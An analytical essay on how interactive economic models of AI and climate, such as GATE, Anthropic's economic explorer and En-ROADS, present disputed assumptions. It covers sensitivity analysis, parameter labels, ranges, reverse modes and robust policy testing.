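Climate Interactive wants governments to act on climate change, and it runs workshops to motivate people as well as inform them. Anthropic sells AI. The AI Futures Project publishes proposals for regulating AI. Epoch AI credits Ege Erdil with starting the GATE project and Tamay Besiroglu with coordinating it. In April 2025, less than a month after GATE's release, the two of them and Matthew Barnett, another contributor, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

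None of this proves bias, since people may found a company or join a campaign because of what they concluded from their models. It is also unclear which results would serve an AI company best, since high growth attracts investors and mass unemployment attracts regulators. A user can learn more by checking which way each modeling choice pushes the results. Climate Interactive left the lowest damage curves off its menu, which makes warming look more costly. The choices in Anthropic's explorer push the results in different directions. Korinek and colleagues used only about a quarter of the productivity gain measured in Claude conversations, which makes AI look less powerful, but they also assumed enough new capital for average wages to rise in every scenario.

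Developers' interests probably influence what a tool covers more than they influence its numbers. En-ROADS includes dozens of ways to cut emissions. The AI Futures Project rebuilt part of its model in 2026 to predict the effects of limiting the computing power available for AI development. Anthropic's explorer does not include such a policy or catastrophic risks. There may be good technical reasons for these omissions, but users can't use the explorer to examine whether to slow AI down.

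### Copies that look right

Until recently, building an interactive economic model took a team of programmers, which limited how many were available to the public. In February 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do this work by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to rebuild the GATE website. Claude Code had the paper, the original page with its documentation, a description of the graphs and the range of every parameter. It quickly produced a working site with sliders and charts, but Epoch AI considered the copy unusable. Many of its predictions were far from GATE's, including a much smaller rise in world output, and some features were missing.

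Epoch AI noticed the errors because it could compare the result with the original. Someone who built a new model in the same way would have no original to check against, and visitors would see a professional-looking page with precise results. In February, the researcher who ran the test gave AI a 10 per cent chance of matching the original by the end of 2026 and an even chance by late 2027. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then. Better tools will make fewer coding mistakes, but an arbitrary damage function or substitution parameter will remain arbitrary.

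Small simulators written by AI are already public. The August 2026 update links to one with three inputs, which the forecasters describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI what they wanted and it wrote the code. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reaches 20-fold. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest possible value, it takes 44 months. Anyone with a calculator can check this tool, but very few people could check a new model of GATE's size, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

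Making models easier to program can also help critics. If two teams independently rebuild a model from its published equations and reproduce its results, the original is less likely to contain a coding error. Outsiders can also use a rebuilt version to change equations that are fixed on the official website.

### Why an explicit model may still be better than an intuition

The AI Futures Project's main defence is that people cannot avoid forecasting. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, an expensive choice whose benefits are spread over a whole career. A person who ignores AI because the predictions are too speculative has in effect assumed that it will not transform the profession soon. The alternative to a flawed model is then an unstated guess, and the group argues in its reply to titotal that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

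An explicit model is also easier to correct. Critics could find a nine-month programming error in the AI 2027 timeline model, and show that it led to an infinite time horizon in 45 months, because the model was written down. They could not have checked Kokotajlo's intuition in the same way. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal and argued that the way to get criticism this good is to publish a wrong answer at length and then listen. Pindyck partly agrees with the climate modellers he criticises, because he also wants experts to write down their assumptions, but in a model simple enough for others to follow.

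titotal's objection is that a model can make a guess more persuasive without making it more accurate. A reader who sees code, graphs and probability ranges may assume that there is strong evidence behind them, and some people had based life decisions on AI 2027. titotal advises them to choose plans that would work under many different futures. The group agrees, but argues that such plans should allow for AI arriving soon.

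Openness also helps only if someone checks the model. The AI 2027 model had only about 300 lines of code, and the group had offered to pay for criticism, but titotal's critique did not appear until June, about two months after publication. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to the dispute, reports that its writer had already explored the code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to almost zero. The writer still missed how strangely the curve behaved and several other problems that titotal found.

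## How should an AI model show which of its parameters are disputed?

Visitors to Anthropic's explorer read that average wages rise in all three scenarios. They would have to open the technical report to learn that this result depends on how readily investors supply capital, and that there is little evidence about this. A builder can show such a dispute on screen in several ways, from a short label to a choice between equations. Each takes up the user's attention, so the builder also has to decide which disputes to show.

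### Labels, sources and named positions

The simplest change is to put policies, facts and value judgements in separate panels. En-ROADS already separates its assumptions from its policy controls. A third panel for values would discourage users from treating the moral weight given to future people as something scientists will one day measure. But some inputs belong in more than one panel. Barrage and Nordhaus set pure time preference to match market interest rates, while Stern set it on ethical grounds, so a builder who puts it under either "facts" or "values" favours one of these approaches.

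A builder can also print a range and a source beside each default. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), written for the agencies that calculated the social cost of carbon, recommends that modellers make clear which features rest on evidence and which on judgement. For the elasticity of capital supply, the label could read, "Default 3. Set by judgement at half of a published value of about 6. Tested from 1 to unlimited." Most people don't know what an elasticity of 3 means in practice, so the label should also explain its effect. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, at the default, a one-percentage-point rise in the net return to capital increases the capital stock by about 26 per cent.

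Labels can also mislead users. GATE cites two respectable sources for its discount rate, but they concern a different quantity. When a range is given without explanation, users can't tell whether it marks physical limits, a 90 per cent interval or just the values the builder happened to try.

Another option is to offer named experts' positions as presets, as the UK 2050 Calculator does with organisations' pathways. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that could be used this way, in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth over a decade. But the forecasts don't all measure the same thing. For example, Epoch AI's covers world output, while McKinsey's covers productivity in 47 countries.

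Someone has to translate each expert's position into the model's inputs, and the expert should approve the translation. Some views will not fit at all. For example, no setting in the explorer represents Davidson's view that automated research speeds up further automation. Presets also need dates, because forecasters change their minds. Two experts' names shown in the same typeface look equally well supported, even when they are not.

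### A choice of equations

Sliders and presets change a model's parameters but not its equations, which are the subject of some of the largest disputes. The National Academies proposed dividing the calculation of the social cost of carbon into four modules: population, output and emissions; the climate; damages; and discounting. Specialists could then improve or replace the damage module without rebuilding the rest. For some steps, the committee preferred one common module to an average over several complete models, because its assumptions are easier for users to see. The Environmental Protection Agency later used four such modules for its 2023 estimate.

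An AI model could have one module for progress in AI, one for its spread through workplaces, one for output and jobs, and one for valuing the results. Some candidates for rival equations already exist. In a review of GATE that Epoch AI published, Golub wanted the substitution parameter to change and asked how the conclusions would differ if the growth curves turned out to be S-shaped instead of exponential.

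Korinek and colleagues plan to link the return on capital to economic growth in a future version of their model, which they say could raise the return substantially. If they add the link as a switch instead of replacing the current equation, users can see how much it changes the results. RAND has done something similar with a growth model, running it many times for a world of AI agents and for one of narrow AI tools. In the model, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster with agents.

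The committee named neglected feedback between modules as their main disadvantage, and this matters more for AI than for the climate. In GATE, a new production equation would also change how fast AI improves, so the modules would have to exchange results every simulated year instead of running one after another.

Switches with three options in each of four modules also create 81 different models, most of which nobody will have tested. And they give users more ways to reach the answer they wanted. Potlogea and Ho had a similar worry about their own work, because the more bottlenecks they added to moderate GATE's results, the harder it became to say whether they were forcing a particular result.

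### Finding the inputs that matter

To decide which disputes to display, a builder can use global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the uncertain inputs together. It divides the variance of a result, a measure of how widely the result spreads, among the inputs that cause it. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) describes the two usual measures, called Sobol' indices. An input's first-order index is

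S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

An analyst calculates the first-order sensitivity index by fixing an input X, averaging the result over all the other inputs, and checking how much that average varies as X changes. The total-order index also counts X's interactions with other inputs, which people miss when they move one slider at a time.

Korinek and colleagues published enough results for a small example. It combines the substantial and extreme scenarios with a capital supply elasticity of either 1 or 6, and treats the four cases as equally likely.

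| Source of variance in 2030 | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| AI scenario alone | 78% | 3% |
| Capital supply alone | 15% | 67% |
| Interaction of the two | 7% | 30% |

Capital supply has a total-order index of 22 per cent for GDP and 97 per cent for the average wage. Readers interested in average wages should therefore look first at the assumptions about investors, while those interested in GDP should concentrate on the assumptions about AI.

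These percentages depend on which values the analyst allows and how likely each one is. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) repeated the analysis for DICE with 19 different probability distributions. Climate sensitivity ranked first every time, while another input moved between second and third. If an input stays at the top in such a test, a builder can be fairly confident that it matters most, but should put little weight on the order of the inputs below it.

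A common method of global sensitivity analysis needs about 1,000 model runs for each input, plus another 2,000. En-ROADS has 250 parameters and takes 60 milliseconds a run, so the analysis would take about four hours, and the builder has to do it only once for each version. GATE would need about 42,000 runs, each of which searches for the best values of 800 numbers. If a search failed, the resulting error would look like an effect of the inputs.

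An input can also have a large effect on a result without affecting the decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) therefore ranks inputs by how much learning their true values would improve a decision. In its example of a costly protective measure, one input strongly affected the estimated benefit, but in some cases no value of that input would have changed the best choice. Similarly, a government that would set up income support whether average wages rose or fell does not need to settle the dispute over capital supply first.

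Experts' forecasts also suggest that AI tools take too little input from users about economics. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only 5.2 per cent of the variance in the forecasts it surveyed. Even when told to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, experts predicted growth of just 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. A user who disagrees with them probably disagrees about how the economy responds to AI, and that response is mostly fixed in advance in the explorer.

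### Ranges, and whether they cost trust

Once a builder knows which inputs matter, the graph can show a range of results instead of a single line. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a 2020 manifesto by Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, recommends varying everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations (quoted in MandE News). This often produces a much wider range of predictions than the modellers had stated. STEPS Centre's *A manifesto for models* summarises the manifesto's advice as examining assumptions, being wary of hubris, paying attention to framing, avoiding spurious precision and acknowledging ignorance.

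Korinek and colleagues already have ranges from their survey. In the middle half of the results, the average wage in 2030 is 0 to 13 per cent higher than without AI, the cognitive wage is between 2 per cent lower and 7 per cent higher, and unemployment is 4 to 6 per cent. Every run used the default capital supply, so these ranges reflect the public's disagreement about AI but not uncertainty about how much capital investors will supply. If capital were scarcer, the low end of the average wage range would fall below the wage without AI.

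Showing a separate range for each outcome also hides which outcomes occur together. Someone who sees that GDP might rise a great deal and that pay for cognitive work might fall could think these are alternatives, although both happen in the extreme scenario. Drawing a few complete scenarios inside the ranges avoids this.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that showing a figure with a numerical range reduced people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. This may ease builders' fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the whole tool. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, some of them readers of the BBC News website. Those who saw a range recognised that the figure was uncertain. Verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more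 than ranges did.

This favours giving a numerical range over a vague warning, such as the explorer's note that actual outcomes "may differ materially". But the experiments concerned facts such as unemployment and migration, where the range came from imperfect measurement. People may react differently to a range that reflects disagreement among experts, or to one wide enough to include both a rise and a fall.

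### Working backwards from a result

A reverse mode starts from an outcome and calculates what would have to be true for it to happen. Suppose a user of the explorer accepts the extreme scenario's assumptions about how much work AI takes over, and asks when average wages would avoid falling. The answer depends on both capital supply and the gain per task, and the paper's equations for an economy at full employment give these combinations:

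| AI makes a task cheaper by a factor of | Lowest elasticity of capital supply at which average wages do not fall |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.2 (extreme scenario) | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 |

At a factor of 1.5, average wages fall even at the explorer's default elasticity of 3, because machines would replace workers but save too little to make up for the lost wages. At a factor of 4, average wages do not fall even if capital is scarce. Two economists who disagree about whether wages will rise or fall can use such a table to find out whether they disagree about investors, the technology or both.

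In a reverse mode, many combinations of inputs lead to the same result, and users may settle on the first one that sounds reasonable. The mode also makes it easier to choose inputs to justify a preferred result. A builder can reduce both problems by showing several combinations together and marking those that lie outside the published evidence.

### Testing a policy across many futures

Officials often need to choose a policy before anyone can settle these disputes. They can use robust decision-making, Lempert and colleagues' method, to look for a policy that works acceptably in many futures. The method starts from a policy instead of a forecast. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle, and the explorer's published results can provide a simple example of it.

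The officials first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. Suppose they want to leave no more than half a million people who lose work to AI without help, and to ensure that no large group loses over a fifth of its pay without compensation. They consider a retraining programme for up to 2.5 million people, and income support that starts when unemployment passes 6 per cent. They are unsure how far AI will advance and how quickly wages will adjust.

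Analysts then run each option through many possible futures. This example uses six. The verdicts are based on numbers of displaced workers, which assume a labour force of about 170 million.

| Future in 2030 | Unemployment | Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | Retraining | Income support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3.9% | +0.4% | Works | Works |
| Substantial | 4.6% | −0.3% | Works | Fails |
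| Substantial, very rigid wages | 5.2% | +1.4% | Works | Fails |
| Extreme, fully flexible wages | 3.1% | −42% | Fails | Fails |
| Extreme | 11.9% | −11.5% | Fails | Works |
| Extreme, very rigid wages | 15.2% | +2.8% | Fails | Works |

In the third step, analysts look for what the failures have in common. Retraining fails when AI automation is extensive, because at least 14 million extra people are out of work or because people keep their jobs at much lower pay. Income support fails in the substantial scenario because unemployment never reaches the 6 per cent that triggers payments. It also fails, less obviously, in the extreme scenario with flexible wages, where unemployment is lower than normal and payments never start, even though cognitive workers lose two-fifths of their pay.

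The officials then compare the trade-offs and look for a better plan. They could start retraining now, keep the 6 per cent trigger for income support, and add wage insurance that starts if cognitive pay drops by a fifth. This combination meets the goals in all six futures but could be expensive. In the future where wages are flexible, replacing half the lost pay would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, or 6 per cent of that economy's GDP. If that is too much, the officials change the plan and repeat the cycle.

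Anthropic's policy pages instead group ideas by how fast AI changes the economy. They list larger payments to displaced workers and possible taxes on automation under the moderate case, and sovereign wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI revenue under the fastest. Such a list is useful to a government that knows which case applies, while robust decision-making is meant for governments that don't know. In the example, it points to unemployment and pay for cognitive work as the two things to watch.

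This approach also has limits. All six futures come from the same equations, and the example leaves out any effect of the programmes on the job market. The conclusions also depend on the goals someone chooses. If the limit on pay losses had been 50 per cent instead of 20, the wage insurance would have seemed unnecessary.

### Running several models on the same question

A single modelling team seldom tests rival equations, partly because the alternatives are hard to see when working with only one model, as *Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (2024) points out. Energy researchers deal with this by giving the same question to several teams. The best-known organiser of these comparisons is the Stanford Energy Modeling Forum, whose working groups have 50 to 100 members, half of whom build models and half of whom use them.

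According to the Stanford Energy Modeling Forum's *About EMF Working Groups*, a study usually takes four to six meetings. The group first defines the problem and chooses the models. After a first set of runs, it checks whether the results are plausible and consistent, then specifies common scenarios and inputs for up to three further rounds. It publishes a summary of about 100 pages for a broad audience and longer technical documents for specialists. "Modeling for Insights Not Numbers" is the motto on the Forum's brochure, *A Communication Bridge Between Modelers and Decisionmakers*.

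If the models still disagree when given the same inputs, the cause must be their equations or settings that nobody aligned. Researchers can also check whether the same inputs matter most in each model. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) compared several climate-economy models this way and found that income per person and energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, had the largest effects on emissions in all of them. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the teams that built the models learned from the same papers and fitted their models to the same data.

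In 2026, the closest equivalents for AI compare forecasts rather than models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has an accompanying tool that lets visitors compare their own forecasts with the economists'. AI Frontiers puts published estimates side by side. Neither runs several models on the same inputs, so neither can show whether two estimates differ because of assumptions about AI or because of the models' equations.

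Huntington's *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* draws on experience at the Forum to recommend diagnostic cases, which are runs designed to reveal how models behave. A small first comparison could automate 27 per cent of the work people do, as in the explorer's extreme scenario, where GDP ends up 32 per cent higher. With the same share automated, people free to move and no extra capital, GATE's production equation gives a rise of 68 per cent. The rise is larger mainly because GATE's equation allows unlimited digital workers on each automated task, whereas in the explorer a person costs only 2.2 times as much as a machine. So the two teams could discuss how much AI saves on a task before they argue about growth rates.

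### Redrawing one wage figure

In the extreme scenario, the explorer's average wage is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. A redesigned display would replace that figure with a sentence: "Average wages could be 9 per cent lower or 30 per cent higher than without AI, depending on how much new capital investors supply. Economists disagree about this." Below it would come a strip with four marked points:

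| Elasticity and its source | Extra capital in 2030, compared with no AI | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: scarce capital, a test value | 34%, or $39 trillion | −9% |
| 3: the default, a judgement | 56%, or $66 trillion | +10% |
| 6: based on Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, for changes over decades | 67%, or $78 trillion | +18% |
| Unlimited: the textbook long run | 82%, or $96 trillion | +30% |

Colour could separate falling wages from rising ones. Interpolating between the published results puts the boundary at an elasticity of about 1.7. This is a little lower than the full-employment equations give, because unemployment in the complete model raises the average pay of those still working. A second line would show cognitive workers, whose pay falls 11.5 per cent at the default, separately from everyone else.

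The dollar amounts come from the paper's capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 and its figure for GDP without AI. They make the dispute much easier to judge, because more people can form a view on whether American firms will add $66 trillion of extra chips, data centres and other equipment by 2030 than on whether an elasticity of 3 is reasonable. That is about two years of US GDP, invested in less than four years. Even if companies raise much of the money abroad, the amount makes the default look generous, and it is not obvious that they could invest the $39 trillion needed at an elasticity of 1 either.

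One objection to these additions is that users already have too much to take in, as Riskmeter's users may have had. Adding ranges, presets and switches to each of GATE's settings would probably give them even more. The redesigned wage figure avoids some of this problem because it adds no controls. It shows four finished results, much like the fixed page that did better than Riskmeter's sliders.

En-ROADS handles the problem with its layered design, and Kapmeier and colleagues write that repeated usability tests keep the mental effort low. They report no experiment on whether the layers improve understanding, and they propose research on how interfaces affect learning. A layer can also hide the assumption that a user most needs to see, as the technical report does with its assumption about capital supply.

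A sensible rule is to show a dispute on the first screen if values that serious experts defend would reverse the headline or change a decision. By that rule, the capital supply setting belongs next to the average wage but not next to GDP, which rises by at least 21 per cent at all four values. Wage rigidity belongs next to unemployment, and most of GATE's forty-odd settings can stay in a lower layer. The builder still decides who counts as a serious expert, so it would help if outsiders chose the ranges. Anthropic could ask each of the 18 economists who commented on the model for a low, a central and a high value for capital supply.
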